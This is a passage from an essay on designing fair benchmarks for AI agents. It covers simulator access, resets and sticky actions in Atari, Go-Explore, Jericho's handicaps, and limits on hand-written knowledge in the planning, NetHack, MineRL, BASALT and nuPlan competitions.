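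On a shopping site, the Back button returns to the previous page but doesn't cancel an order. Suppose an agent working on a copy of the site places ten trial orders, checks which one has the right total, resets the server and then places that order again. It would pass the test, but on the live site all ten trial orders would have been real purchases. The score shows that the agent can find the right order when it can undo its mistakes, so it gives an employer little evidence of how reliable the agent would be on the live site.

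Other agents search using predictions instead of the real simulator. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, covers agents that use a model of a text environment to simulate an action's consequences before taking it. Looking one step ahead takes little compute but misses later consequences, and the compute needed grows exponentially with search depth. *Lookahead-R* (2026) uses this approach to choose software tools. The paper describes querying real tools during the search as too expensive, so it uses a model that predicts whether a call will succeed, how long it will take and how useful it will be.

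The predictor can itself be a language model. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a model simulates the environment using records of what the real one did. It is instructed to reproduce the real environment's errors and failures, and to record its uncertainty when it has to make up content that it can't determine. For robots, *Rollback* (2026) branches inside a learned video model. In tabletop curling, where a real stone can't be put back and made to slide in exactly the same way, two-thirds of the imagined continuations from one opening succeeded, compared with one-third from another.

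An organiser has little reason to limit this kind of search, because any wrong predictions will show up in the agent's real actions. The organiser only needs to count the real actions, including those the agent later tries to undo.

### What the system will have when people use it

These cases suggest a test that an organiser can apply before anyone enters. The agent may plan with an exact, restorable simulator during the benchmark if one will also be available where people will use the system, and not otherwise.

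The answer is mostly yes for chess programs and coding agents, and no for shopping agents and robots. The same technique can therefore be fine in one benchmark and misleading in another. For example, programmers routinely restore old versions of a program, but shoppers can't ordinarily restore an earlier bank balance.

Whether the simulator can be restored to an earlier state matters as much as whether it is exact. A live website gives exact information about itself, but each query may change it. Speed also matters, because an Atari planner that needs 15 seconds per action can't play at normal speed even with an exact simulator. Guo and colleagues called such planners unrealistic both because they have access to hidden memory and because they are slow. And if the game involves chance, a copy with the same random seed reveals future random outcomes to the agent, which no simulator in ordinary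 use can do.

The test gives the wrong answer for MuZero. It would allow MuZero to search with the rules of chess, because they are available everywhere, but that would have defeated the purpose of the experiment. Schrittwieser and colleagues wanted to show that a program could learn its own model. That is a claim about a method, so it doesn't matter what a chess player has available in practice. For Atari, the test gives almost no answer, because nobody has a practical use for a *Seaquest* player. In both cases, the decision has to rest on the published claim. The test works best as a default for benchmarks that predict how a system will do at real work.

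The rule also needs some adjustment where people have a good but imperfect simulator, as engineers often do. Forbidding the simulator because it is inexact would be unrealistic. The organiser can give every entrant the same imperfect simulator to plan with, then score the agents on the real system or on a simulator that differs from the first in known ways.

The best argument for allowing exact access is that it isolates planning skill. A planner's result depends on both its search and its model, so a researcher who wants to measure one should hold the other fixed. Lipovetzky and colleagues could attribute the *Freeway* result to the search because every program had the same emulator. *Which Model to Trust* (2021) instead compares several learned models by giving them the same crude planner, which tries 500 random sequences of 20 actions and follows the best. The authors chose this planner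 partly because its results depend heavily on the model's accuracy.

The argument against letting the agent plan with the real simulator is that it removes the modelling problem, which is often the harder part. On simulated robot-control tasks, methods that learn the dynamics tend to level off well below methods that plan with the true dynamics, and more data doesn't close the gap. A score earned with the simulator will then overstate what the system can do without it. Scores may also rank systems in the wrong order, because a planner that searches very thoroughly should do well with an exact model, but with a flawed one it may be the quickest to find plans that work only because of the model's errors.

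The first argument should prevail if the benchmark tests how well an agent chooses under known rules, but the second is close to decisive if it tests how the agent handles unfamiliar environments.

### Ban, budget, separate track or baseline

A ban is the simplest rule to state. It could read: "During the scored run, the agent may get information from the test environment, or from any copy of it, only through scored actions." This does not restrict training, and it permits learned models, however accurate. It does not cover hand-coded physics or game rules, so those need a separate rule. The ban also works only if it is enforced, which becomes difficult when the agent can write and run code.

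The organiser can set a budget by allowing a fixed number of simulator calls. Calls are a better unit than seconds because an agent on faster hardware can make more calls per second. Lipovetzky and colleagues limited the number of simulated frames, which also limited running time because their programs spent most of it in the emulator.

The budget has to be well below what blind search needs. In the grid puzzle, 1,600 calls are enough to search everything, so a limit of 2,000 would restrict nobody, while a limit of 100 would force the agent to choose what to look at. PHYRE allows 100 attempts on puzzles that can take thousands of random guesses. Publishing results at two or three budgets would be sensible, because the *Asterix* score depended so much on search time.

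Separate tracks, one for agents that plan with the real simulator and one for agents that don't, suit a benchmark that has enough entrants for both and two claims worth testing. Planners then compete only with planners, and nobody has to decide which kind of agent is legitimate. The organiser should keep the two rankings separate in every table and press release, because readers who see both in one list will assume that the higher score is better.

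The last option is to run the search as a baseline and leave it out of the ranking. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter et al., 2021) compared different ways of learning a model against planning on the simulator itself. The baseline shows entrants how many points they lose by using a learned model. If an agent scores 60 with a learned model and the same planner scores 95 with the real simulator, the agent loses 35 points because of its model. If the simulator only raises the score to 62, a better model won't help much and the developer should work on the planner. The baseline is a true upper bound only if its search is exhaustive.

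Given the claim they published, the designers of the grid puzzle should ban simulator calls at test time and run the copier themselves. They can list its 12-move result above the table, unranked and labeled as the shortest possible solution, and rank the explorer first with 60 moves.

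## Set the rules on resets, saved states and randomness

In a deterministic environment, the same moves from the same starting point always lead to the same result. An agent that can restart such an environment at any time, or return it to an earlier state, can use the test itself as its simulator, even if the rules ban simulator calls.

### A restart is a slow simulator call

The copier needed at most 1,600 simulator calls to solve the grid puzzle. An agent without a copy can make the same trials in the real puzzle if the organiser lets it save the puzzle's state and restore it after each trial.

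The search still works if the organiser removes the save function and leaves only a restart button. To try a move from a given position, the agent restarts, replays the moves that led there and then makes the new one. Each trial takes at most 12 moves, so the whole search takes at most 19,200. If the organiser publishes only the best run, the agent gets credit for a 12-move solution, as the copier did.

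In a deterministic environment, an agent can also score well by memorising a sequence of actions, which engineers call open-loop control. The sequence only has to work once, whereas a good policy, a rule that picks an action from what the agent currently sees, has to cope with every situation it might meet. If a blind jump between two monsters succeeds one time in a thousand, an agent that has recorded the successful attempt can repeat it every time, because the monsters will be in the same places.

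Replaying saved moves can greatly raise a score. Irpan (2018), in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, describes a 2017 system that scored a million points on *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the human record was 266,330. Whenever the system completed a level, it saved its moves and replayed them the next time that level came up. It scored about 25,000 without the replays.

### The Brute and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the emulator that researchers use is deterministic too. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested how far a program called the Brute could get by exploiting this determinism.

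The Brute treats the full history of actions and screens since the start of the game as its current state. It keeps a tree of all the histories it has played, and records what followed each action and how many points the action earned. One trial per action is enough because the result can't change. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the tree to find the best total it has reached from each point. It plays the best path so far, but occasionally takes a random action in case there is a better path. Two histories that lead to the same position remain separate in the tree, so nothing the Brute learns from one carries over to the other.

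Machado and colleagues compared it with DQN, the neural-network learner that Guo and colleagues had also used as a baseline. Each program played 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over its last 100 games. The "sticky" columns show the scores after the researchers added some randomness.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
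| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*, and less than DQN on the other three. In an earlier evaluation with a different protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Anyone reading only those scores would have thought it was a strong general game player.

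The randomness that exposed it comes from a rule called sticky actions. At each frame, the environment carries out the agent's chosen action with probability 0.75 and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. If an agent makes a new decision every four frames, its action starts late a quarter of the time, but is lost entirely only if the environment repeats the previous action on all four frames, which has a probability of about 0.4%. The agent can also choose a different action during a delay. In *Q\*bert*, where one hop off the pyramid loses a life, it can switch to doing nothing before it reaches the edge.

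Machado and colleagues wanted a rule that wouldn't make the games harder for agents that don't rely on determinism, and they nearly found one. DQN lost at most 11% of its score on any of the five games, but another program, which learned from hand-designed screen features, lost about a fifth of its score on *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*.

They preferred sticky actions to several methods already in use. The most common was to make the agent do nothing for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of each game. These "no-ops" don't interfere with the agent's choices, but the game is deterministic afterward, so programs like the Brute still do well. In *Freeway* they have no effect at all. Starting from random points in a human's game also leaves the rest of the game deterministic. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones adds randomness throughout, but it can make a careful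 player fall off the pyramid.

Suppose the environment applies the rule once per move in the grid puzzle. The script-follower then has a 0.75¹², or about 3.2%, chance of running all 12 memorised moves unaltered. This assumes that the draws are independent and that each move, including the first, differs from the action before it, so that every repeat changes the move. But real routes have straight stretches, where repeating the last move is the same as making the next one. If the agent starts from rest and the route has only three turns, only three draws matter, and the script runs unaltered 0.75³, or about 42%, of the time.

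So sticky actions are a strong check for scripts in a game that lasts thousands of frames, but a single run of a short puzzle could easily miss one. They would also make it harder for the explorer to learn what "right" does from a handful of presses, because it has only about 60 moves in which to average out the noise, whereas DQN had 50 million frames.

### Go-Explore and the argument over Montezuma's Revenge

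A year later the argument moved from testing to training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores a tomb and must often take many correct actions in a row before earning any points. *Pitfall* is harder, with 32 rewards spread over 255 rooms and small penalties almost everywhere else. In November 2018, Lehman, Clune and Stanley announced in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that a system built at Uber had scored about 40 times the previous best on *Montezuma's Revenge*. It had also scored over 21,000 on *Pitfall*, where they knew of no learning algorithm that had scored above zero.

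In the first of its two phases, Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached, with the best sequence of moves to each. It picks a place, returns to it, takes random actions, and adds whatever it finds to the archive. This phase uses no neural network. Go-Explore returns to a place by loading a saved emulator state, and it solved the first level 45 times faster this way than by replaying the moves.

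The first phase produces memorised sequences that fail if anything changes. The second phase, called robustification, trains a neural network to imitate them. The network starts near the end of a successful sequence, and once it can finish from there, it starts from further back. The researchers add randomness during this phase, so the final network has to respond to its current input.

One version recognised places by shrinking the screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels, which needs no knowledge of the game. The other, which produced the headline scores, used features that the researchers had chosen for the game, such as the character's position, the room and the number of keys held.

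Critics objected to both the training and the test. Julian Togelius, a games AI researcher, said in The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest* (2018) that Go-Explore "throws the whole RL [reinforcement learning] problem overboard and decides to simply search instead". He thought Go-Explore might suit robots in a warehouse whose layout never changes. Rupam Mahmood, a robotics researcher, pointed out that the real world isn't deterministic and keeps changing while an agent computes.

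Irpan objected that Go-Explore was tested only with random no-ops, while the record it claimed to beat was set by a program tested with sticky actions. He expected this to be easy to fix and was more concerned about the training. Both phases of Go-Explore relied on choosing where the agent starts, which can matter more than the choice of learning algorithm.

He also doubted that robustification would always work. In his example, an archer can aim at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points or a wide one worth 50. The tiny one is better without wind, but an archer who memorises that shot may find it impossible to make it robust to strong, unpredictable wind. An archer who had trained in the wind would have picked the wide one.

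Lehman and colleagues replied within a week that they hadn't known the field was moving to sticky actions. They tested their existing networks under the new rule, and the scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* fell to 72,543 with game knowledge and 19,540 without (their note swaps these two scores, apparently by mistake). Both were still above the old record of 11,347. Networks retrained with sticky actions did much better.

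They kept their position on training, arguing that if a robot will learn in a simulator anyway and the finished policy copes with randomness, it should not matter that the simulator was deterministic for part of the training. They accepted that some agents have to learn directly in the real world, and proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases. They also conceded that they had no result for the version with randomness throughout training, where an earlier program still held the record.

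That result came from a longer paper, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), which *Nature* published in 2021. The paper includes a version that trains a policy to return to a chosen place, with randomness on from the start, and never restores a saved state.

| Version | Randomness in the test | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018, no game knowledge | No-ops | 35,410 | No reward found |
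| November 2018, game knowledge | No-ops | 469,209 | Over 21,000 |
| December 2018, no game knowledge | Sticky actions | 33,836 | Not reported |
| December 2018, game knowledge | Sticky actions | 281,264 | 20,527 |
| 2020 paper, restore, no game knowledge | Sticky actions | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2020 paper, restore, game knowledge | Sticky actions | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2020 paper, returns by policy, game knowledge | Sticky actions | 97,728 | 20,093 |

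The score of 97,728 in the last row is still far above any earlier program's, so Go-Explore was more than a trick with saved states. But with game knowledge in both cases, the version that could restore saved states scored almost 18 times as much on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Some of that gap may come from training time, since the policy version was still improving when its run ended. The researchers tested the policy version only with game knowledge, so the result doesn't show how well the method works without both restoring and game knowledge.

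Irpan's archery worry has some support too. In 2018 the first phase found sequences worth over 60,000 points on *Pitfall*, but the researchers could only produce robust versions of those worth about 21,000. They suspected a different cause, which was that some rooms look identical but need different actions. Ecoffet and colleagues later accepted that lucky sequences might be impossible to repeat in some environments, but reported no major trouble with this in their own experiments.

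Most of the dispute was about what "solved" meant. Go-Explore had solved *Montezuma's Revenge* by December 2018 if the word means that a program can finish the game despite random disturbances. If it means that a method can learn the game without being able to rewind it, the evidence came with the policy version. Irpan made much the same point when he placed benchmarks on a spectrum, though nobody had written down where *Montezuma's Revenge* belonged on it. At one end are chess and self-driving cars, where people accept any method that works. At the other are toy problems that are trivial for anyone who knows their equations, and interesting only because researchers agree not to use those equations.

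### Jericho's list of handicaps

Text adventures show how to disclose such aids. The player types commands such as "open chest" and reads what happens. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Fiction Games*, introduced Jericho, a platform that connects agents to these games. It offers five optional aids, which they call handicaps:

- a fixed random seed, which makes the game deterministic
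- saving and loading
- the game's own vocabulary and command templates
- the game's internal record of where every object is
- a check for whether a command changed the world, which gives a list of valid actions.

They report which handicaps each of their agents used, and ask other researchers to do the same.

The last item helps the agent most, though it looks the most harmless. A 700-word vocabulary allows 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred do anything in a given situation. To find them, Jericho saves the game, tries a candidate command, checks whether the world changed and restores the saved state, then repeats this for every candidate. An agent that receives the resulting list therefore benefits from a one-step simulator search, even if it never calls the simulator itself. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments*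 (2023), a later paper that uses Jericho, notes that these checks make the environment much slower.

An agent that chose from the valid-action list averaged 10.7% of the available score across the games. One that had to build its own commands from templates, and used the list only as a training aid, averaged 6.1%. A third agent, NAIL, averaged 4.9% with no special aids, no training on the games and a single attempt at each. Choosing at random from a few standard commands scored 1.8%. If these differences in setup weren't disclosed, NAIL would look like the worst of the three designs, even though its task was much harder.

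However, the list's five handicaps don't cover hand-written rules, such as those NAIL relies on to map rooms and judge which commands work. An organiser who borrows the format should add a line for these rules, and another for whether the agent used each aid in training, in the test or both. Stating when each aid was used would have prevented much of the argument about Go-Explore.

### What to allow, and what it costs

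Existing environments handle resets, saved states and randomness differently. In Atari research, Ecoffet and colleagues treated sticky actions as the community standard in 2020 and no-ops as obsolete. They left out other researchers' results that had been tested only with no-ops, although they had used that test themselves two years earlier. Jericho allows saving and loading and relies on disclosure. PHYRE counts resets, and Continual-ARC uses fresh seeds and private rules.

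*Restore in training only* suits systems that people will train in a simulator anyway. In one of Ecoffet and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, and earned a reward only for succeeding. A standard learning algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore, which restored states during exploration, produced policies that worked in 99% of cases. However, a score earned under this rule doesn't support any claim about learning where nobody can restore states. The organiser also has to trust what entrants say about their training, or run it for them. The test still needs randomness, or an entrant using Go-Explore can skip its second phase and submit the memorised sequence.

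*Randomised starts* are easy to implement and leave the agent in full control of its actions, but they must vary enough. Up to 30 no-ops gives only 31 starting points, so a program could store 31 action sequences and use the first few screens to tell which one it needs. Starting in the middle of a game makes scores hard to compare. A full game of *Pong* is worth up to 21 points, but an agent that starts late can't earn them all.

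*Fresh seeds* give each scored run a new layout, which prevents memorising more effectively as long as entrants don't know the seeds in advance. They are the better choice for the grid puzzle, because moving the key breaks the script without changing what the buttons do. The designers have to check that every layout is solvable and about equally hard. They also need more runs, because the score depends partly on which layouts are drawn. If an agent finishes 80% of layouts, a test on 25 of them has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and reducing that to 2 points takes 400 layouts.

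Whatever kind of randomness a benchmark uses, organisers should also stop entrants from picking their luckiest run. They can require entrants to score their chosen network again on new games. Ecoffet and colleagues did this with 1,000 new games, after testing many saved versions of each network and choosing the best.

*Counted resets* let the agent start again but add the moves from every attempt to its total. The restart search in the grid puzzle would then count as up to 19,200 moves instead of 12. Banning restarts would be simpler, but in a game with irreversible mistakes it would end the run of any agent that learned about a trap by falling into it. Counting resets lets that agent continue, though it still favours a cautious agent over one that learns quickly by failing. The organiser has to keep the log, because an agent's own count may leave out abandoned attempts.

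## Decide how much hand-written knowledge to allow

Fresh seeds stop a memorised script from working, because the key is in a different place in each run. But a developer who has already played the grid puzzle can still write in the rule "pick up the small bright square, then walk into whatever blocked you". That rule works on every layout without simulator calls, and an agent that follows it should easily beat the explorer's 60 moves, even though the developer worked out what the key does for it.

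The organiser can't ban all hand-written knowledge, since even the explorer is built on the assumption that a button does the same thing everywhere. They have to decide how specific a rule may be.

### A scale from general assumptions to stored answers

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Where else it would help |
|---|---|---|
| General assumption | Objects persist when nothing disturbs them | Nearly every game, and most physical tasks |
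| Domain knowledge | A route-finder for grids | Other grid games, warehouse robots |
| Benchmark rule | Click small shapes in rare colours first | Other games in the same benchmark, and a few that resemble them |
| Stored answer | The 12 button presses | Nowhere |

A rule's place on the scale depends on which other tasks it would help with, as shown in the last column. Entrants can test this by running the agent with and without the rule on a task from outside the benchmark. An entrant who calls a rule general should be able to name one where it helps.

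*ARC-AGI-3* limits its games to basic ideas at the general end of the scale. These include object persistence, symmetry, holes, inside and outside, falling and bouncing, and the idea that some objects pursue goals. The designers expect every human player to already have these ideas, so building them into an agent gives it no advantage over a person.

The test shows how widely a rule applies, but a widely useful rule may still solve most of a particular benchmark. A route-finder helps in thousands of grid games, and it solves every puzzle in a maze benchmark on its own. So the organiser also has to ask whether the rule does what the score is meant to measure. The grid puzzle's published claim is about working out unfamiliar rules and explicitly excludes finding short routes, so a built-in route-finder does no harm there.

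A general rule can also contain a specific choice. "Prefer small shapes" would help in many games, but the developer has to decide what counts as small. If they choose nine pixels after studying the benchmark's public games, the rule includes knowledge of those games.

### Planning competitions ranked hand-coded planners separately

Researchers have compared automated planners at the International Planning Competition since 1998, on problems such as delivering parcels by lorry. Some planners accept advice that a person writes for each type of problem, such as "unload a parcel only at its destination", in addition to the problem's formal description. In 1998 the organisers allowed this advice, but nobody used it. In 2000 a few entrants did, and the organisers separated them from the planners that ran without it.

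*The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2003) reports the 2002 results, when three of the fourteen planners used hand-coded advice. The table shows those three and the three unaided planners that solved the most problems.

| Planner | Hand-coded advice | Problems attempted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | Yes | 904 | 899 |
| TLPlan | Yes | 894 | 894 |
| TALPlanner | Yes | 610 | 610 |
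| LPG | No | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | No | 508 | 331 |
| FF | No | 284 | 237 |

The planners attempted different numbers of problems because entrants chose which divisions to enter and the organisers set an extra batch of large problems for the hand-coded planners. FF had no hand-written advice but still solved 70 of the 76 large problems it tried.

The advice mainly improved speed. On the smaller problems, which both kinds of planner attempted, the best planners with advice were consistently faster than the best ones without it, but they didn't consistently find better plans. In the division where each action took a fixed time, LPG, which planned without advice, found better plans than TLPlan, which used it.

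A person can also contribute an understanding of what the organisers want beyond the stated goal. In one set of problems, satellites had to end up pointing at particular sites, which was trivial, but the organisers scored each plan by how much data the satellites collected along the way. FF met the stated goal in as few steps as it could and collected nothing. TLPlan and SHOP2 collected far more than either of the unaided planners that tried these problems, presumably because the people who wrote their advice had read the scoring rule and knew that data counted.

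Long and Fox hoped to measure how much work it took to write the advice, but found no useful way to do it. Entrants had about two months to study the new problems, write rules and test them, and at least one said that its results would have been much worse with less time. Long (2003) points out that even a fixed time limit would leave the entries hard to compare, because teams differ in size and experience. SHOP2's 899 solutions are therefore the work of a program plus an unknown amount of human labour, and Long and Fox accept that nobody can divide the credit. The organisers still marked which entries relied on that labour by giving the two groups separate prizes.

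### NetHack's best "neural" agent was half hand-written

Labels are harder to apply when one program mixes hand-written and learned parts. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest with separate tracks for symbolic agents, which follow rules people wrote, and neural agents, which use a trained neural network. In NetHack, the player descends through about 50 randomly generated dungeon levels to fetch an amulet, and starts again in a new dungeon after dying.

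Symbolic agents took the top three places overall, and the best of them had nearly three times the median score of the best neural entry. The winner, AutoAscend, encoded a good player's habits as dozens of pages' worth of strategies, with conditions for switching between them. It ate fresh, safe corpses until it was full, and if it found none, it ate rations when it got hungry. As a last resort, it prayed when it was fainting, but no more than once every 500 turns. An agent that learns by trial and error would probably have to starve many times to discover the rule about praying.

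RAPH, which won the neural track, used a trained network only for fighting. Its developers hand-coded exploring, eating, managing equipment and the choice of what to do next. The track's full title specified "substantial use" of a neural network, so RAPH was within the rules. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the symbolic lead at more than fourfold instead of nearly threefold, perhaps because it doesn't count the hybrid as neural. Measuring how far learning alone had got requires a comparison that excludes hybrids.

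Some of the hand-written rules helped only with the contest's scoring. The organisers ranked entries by their median in-game score over thousands of games and made every agent play strong and weak characters in turn. Several agents stayed on the top level of the dungeon, where the monsters are less dangerous, and some ended a game once they had enough points, which left more time for the other games. Neither tactic brings a player closer to the amulet. No agent came close to winning: AutoAscend's median of 5,300 was just above a beginner's score, while winning human runs average 6.98 million. On the scale, the food rules are domain knowledge and the early exits are benchmark rules, but the published score doesn't separate their effects.

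Hand-written knowledge can also get into an agent through its training data. Piterbarg and colleagues changed the winning symbolic agent to record which strategy it was following as it played, then trained neural networks on the recordings. Their best network beat earlier fully neural agents by 127% in median score when it learned from recordings alone, and by 25% when agents could also practise in the game. It remained well behind the best symbolic agents, and making the network larger didn't close the gap.

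A person's rule about praying shaped what that network learned, even though the network contains no code about praying. An organiser who restricts hand-written rules should therefore say whether entrants may train on games played by a program that uses them.

### MineRL tried to keep hand-written knowledge out

In the MineRL competitions, an agent had to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks and build with them. Getting a diamond requires wood, then stone, then iron, and better tools at each stage. The agent earned points once per game for each of 12 milestones, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond, so the maximum score was 1,571.

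*The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) sets out rules that required entrants to train a model "without relying on human domain knowledge". That wording is vague, but *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) made it usable by giving pairs of examples.

| Allowed | Banned |
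|---|---|
| A reward for curiosity | A bonus for coming across particular objects |
| A controller that learns when to switch between skills | A controller that switches on conditions a person wrote |
| Acting on every second time step, using the last two observations | A hand-specified edge detector applied to the image |

The first pair follows the scale, because curiosity helps in almost any game and a bonus for iron ore helps in very few. The edge detector doesn't fit the scale. It finds outlines in images, which would help with nearly any task that involves a camera, so a test based on breadth alone would have allowed it. The organisers presumably banned it because they wanted research on learning from raw pixels, and an edge detector hand-codes part of what the agent was supposed to learn.

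Guss and colleagues designed their competition to enforce its limits on hand-written knowledge. In 2019 the organisers changed the game's textures and dynamics for the final round, but small specialised routines still worked. For 2020 they also used a neural network to translate every action and inventory reading into a list of 64 numbers with no readable meaning, so a developer could no longer write "if you have three planks, craft a pickaxe". In the final round, entrants submitted only their training code. The organisers changed the encoding and trained each agent from scratch, with a limit of four days on one graphics processor and 8 million frames of play.

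This partly worked. Entrants stopped designing actions by hand, and many used the same general technique to group similar actions. But they still knew that the game was Minecraft, and Guss and colleagues concede that this knowledge showed up in the structure of the agents, for example in the popular choice to split the task into stages. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the entry that finished first in 2020, with 72.51 points, later lost its place for breaking the rules. The next best entry had 39.55. Disguised controls, retraining and code inspection hadn't caught the problem before the results came out.

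In 2021 the organisers kept the restricted track and added an open one that allowed any technique. Three teams reached the top ten in both tracks.

| Team | Restricted track, final round | Open track |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 22.97 | 645.55 |
| X3 | 76.97 | 442.38 |
| zhongguodui | 8.84 | 349.97 |

The open track also lifted the limits on training, so hand-written knowledge doesn't explain the whole difference. WinOrGoHome's open entry learned from 625 million frames, using 20 actions that its developers had designed, and found a diamond in 21 of 100 games. X3's developers hard-coded every stage except chopping down trees, and their agent found a diamond in about 10% of games. Nobody had obtained a diamond in the earlier MineRL competitions.

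Kanervisto and colleagues explain why this mixture works. Crafting a tool takes a single if-then statement, but an agent that learns by trial and error needs the right items before it can try, and it gets the reward only once per game. Finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to code by hand and much easier to learn. They recommend that other competitions run both tracks. They found the open-track entries less interesting as research, but the track brought in newcomers and allowed a fairer comparison between hand-written and learned agents.

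### BASALT allowed almost anything

BASALT, the competition for methods that learn from human feedback, was set in the same game, but its organisers didn't require anyone to use such methods. Agents had to find a cave, build a waterfall and take a picture of it, pen up animals in a village, and build a house in the village's style. People watched pairs of videos and chose the better agent. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) announced only one restriction on technique, a ban on extracting data from the Minecraft simulator beyond what the organisers supplied, because nobody can do that in the real world.

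In an online discussion of the plan, a critic pointed out that entrants could hand-write heuristics (rules of thumb) and reward functions (formulas that score an agent's behaviour during training), and thought the benchmark might then diverge from its stated aim. An organiser replied that this freedom was part of the test. AI safety researchers say it is hard to specify in code what people want from an agent. If that is true, the organiser argued, there should be tasks on which entrants do badly however hard they try to specify it. The organiser was less confident about heuristics, because the four tasks might be simple enough for them, but predicted that they would also fail unless somebody put in a great deal of work.

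Another suggestion was that developers shouldn't know the tasks in advance. The organiser answered that developers do know them in real deployments, and that a benchmark shouldn't ban what a sensible developer would do. The critic wasn't satisfied, and could imagine a hand-written program building the waterfall without machine learning, given enormous effort. The critic also doubted that the same approach would carry over to harder tasks, and wouldn't have minded the loose rules if the task had been to follow any instruction in plain language. The organiser accepted that a hand-written solution was possible, and said the team had already dropped a couple of tasks that looked too easy to hand-code.

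The critic then tested the one ban with the example of a developer who has the game engine generate thousands of pictures of trees, trains a network on them to recognise trees, and builds that network into the agent. The organiser said this would break the rules, and that the team would read the training code to look for such violations. Entrants also couldn't use pretrained models that weren't public before the competition began. But somebody could still use the simulator's internals to choose a few settings and type them into the code, and the organiser admitted the team might not notice. Outside the competition, the organiser was relying on researchers' honesty and on the embarrassment of publishing a paper about special-case heuristics.

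Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the first winning team, KAIROS, combined learned and hand-written parts. A learned policy moved the agent around, and a network trained on about 82,000 labelled images identified what was in view. People wrote most of the rest by hand. In the cave task, for example, a hand-written rule made the agent throw a snowball to end the game whenever the network was confident that the agent was inside a cave.

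KAIROS scored 0.67 on a scale where 0 is that year's average entry. The next two teams scored 0.61 and 0.55, close enough that a second round of judging might have changed the order. KAIROS's lead came entirely from the waterfall task, where it scored 2.81 and no other team scored above 0.21. It scored slightly below average in the cave task. The second-placed team used one learning method for all four tasks, with little knowledge of the game.

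The margin was wider in 2022. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winner, GoUp, scored 0.73 and the next team 0.13, while two expert human players scored 2.17 and 2.43. GoUp's developers wrote scripts for whatever they could describe precisely and trained networks for the rest, such as spotting animals.

Both the organiser and the critic were partly right. Neither winner relied on heuristics alone, and the best agents stayed far below human players, as the organiser had predicted. But hand-written parts helped to win in both years, and the ranking didn't reward the method the competition existed to promote. None of the top three teams in 2021 used live human feedback. In 2022 KAIROS followed the organisers' intent closely. Its agent learned from people's choices between pairs of videos, and it scored −0.36, slightly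 below the baseline the organisers had provided.

The organisers had prepared for this in 2022 by letting each adviser give a $1,000 research prize to the approach they found most interesting. KAIROS won one, and GoUp didn't. Milani and colleagues treat such prizes as an alternative to strict rules, which take work to check and need constant explaining. Loose rules did save effort, since entrants asked hardly any questions about them in 2021. But the prizes were small compared with GoUp's $7,000, and a reader who looks only at the ranking won't see them. BASALT's rules suit the claim that a machine can do these four tasks, but the organisers would also have needed a restricted track to support a claim about learning from human feedback.

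### In driving, a rule that works is a solution

Guss and colleagues worked to keep hand-written rules out of Minecraft, but they make an exception for fields such as robotics and self-driving, where they say solving the task is worth more than any resulting advance in method.

A largely rule-based planner won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which tested planners for self-driving cars in simulations built from recorded city traffic. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023) describes the winning planner. It follows the centre of the lane and uses an established formula to keep its distance from the car ahead. At each step it generates 15 variants of this behaviour, with different speeds and sideways offsets, tries them in its own simple simulation, and picks the one that does best on safety, progress and comfort. A small learned component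 adjusts only the later part of the planned path. This adjustment made the plan match the recorded human driver's path much more closely, but had almost no effect on how well the car drove in simulation.

Following a lane and keeping a distance are domain knowledge, useful on any road. The formula that picks among the 15 variants is more like a benchmark rule, because it closely follows the challenge's own scoring. The planner also never changes lanes, because attempts to do so often led to collisions, which lost many points. A carmaker could use much of this planner and wouldn't mind that people wrote it, but would object that it never changes lanes. The organiser of a driving benchmark should therefore worry less about who wrote the rules and more about including the situations that matter on real roads.

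### The argument over the bitter lesson

Some researchers distrust hand-written knowledge even when it gives the best results. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that building in human knowledge helps in the short run but holds a field back later. He cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where he says search and learning, general methods that make use of growing computing power, eventually overtook the systems with the most human knowledge built in.

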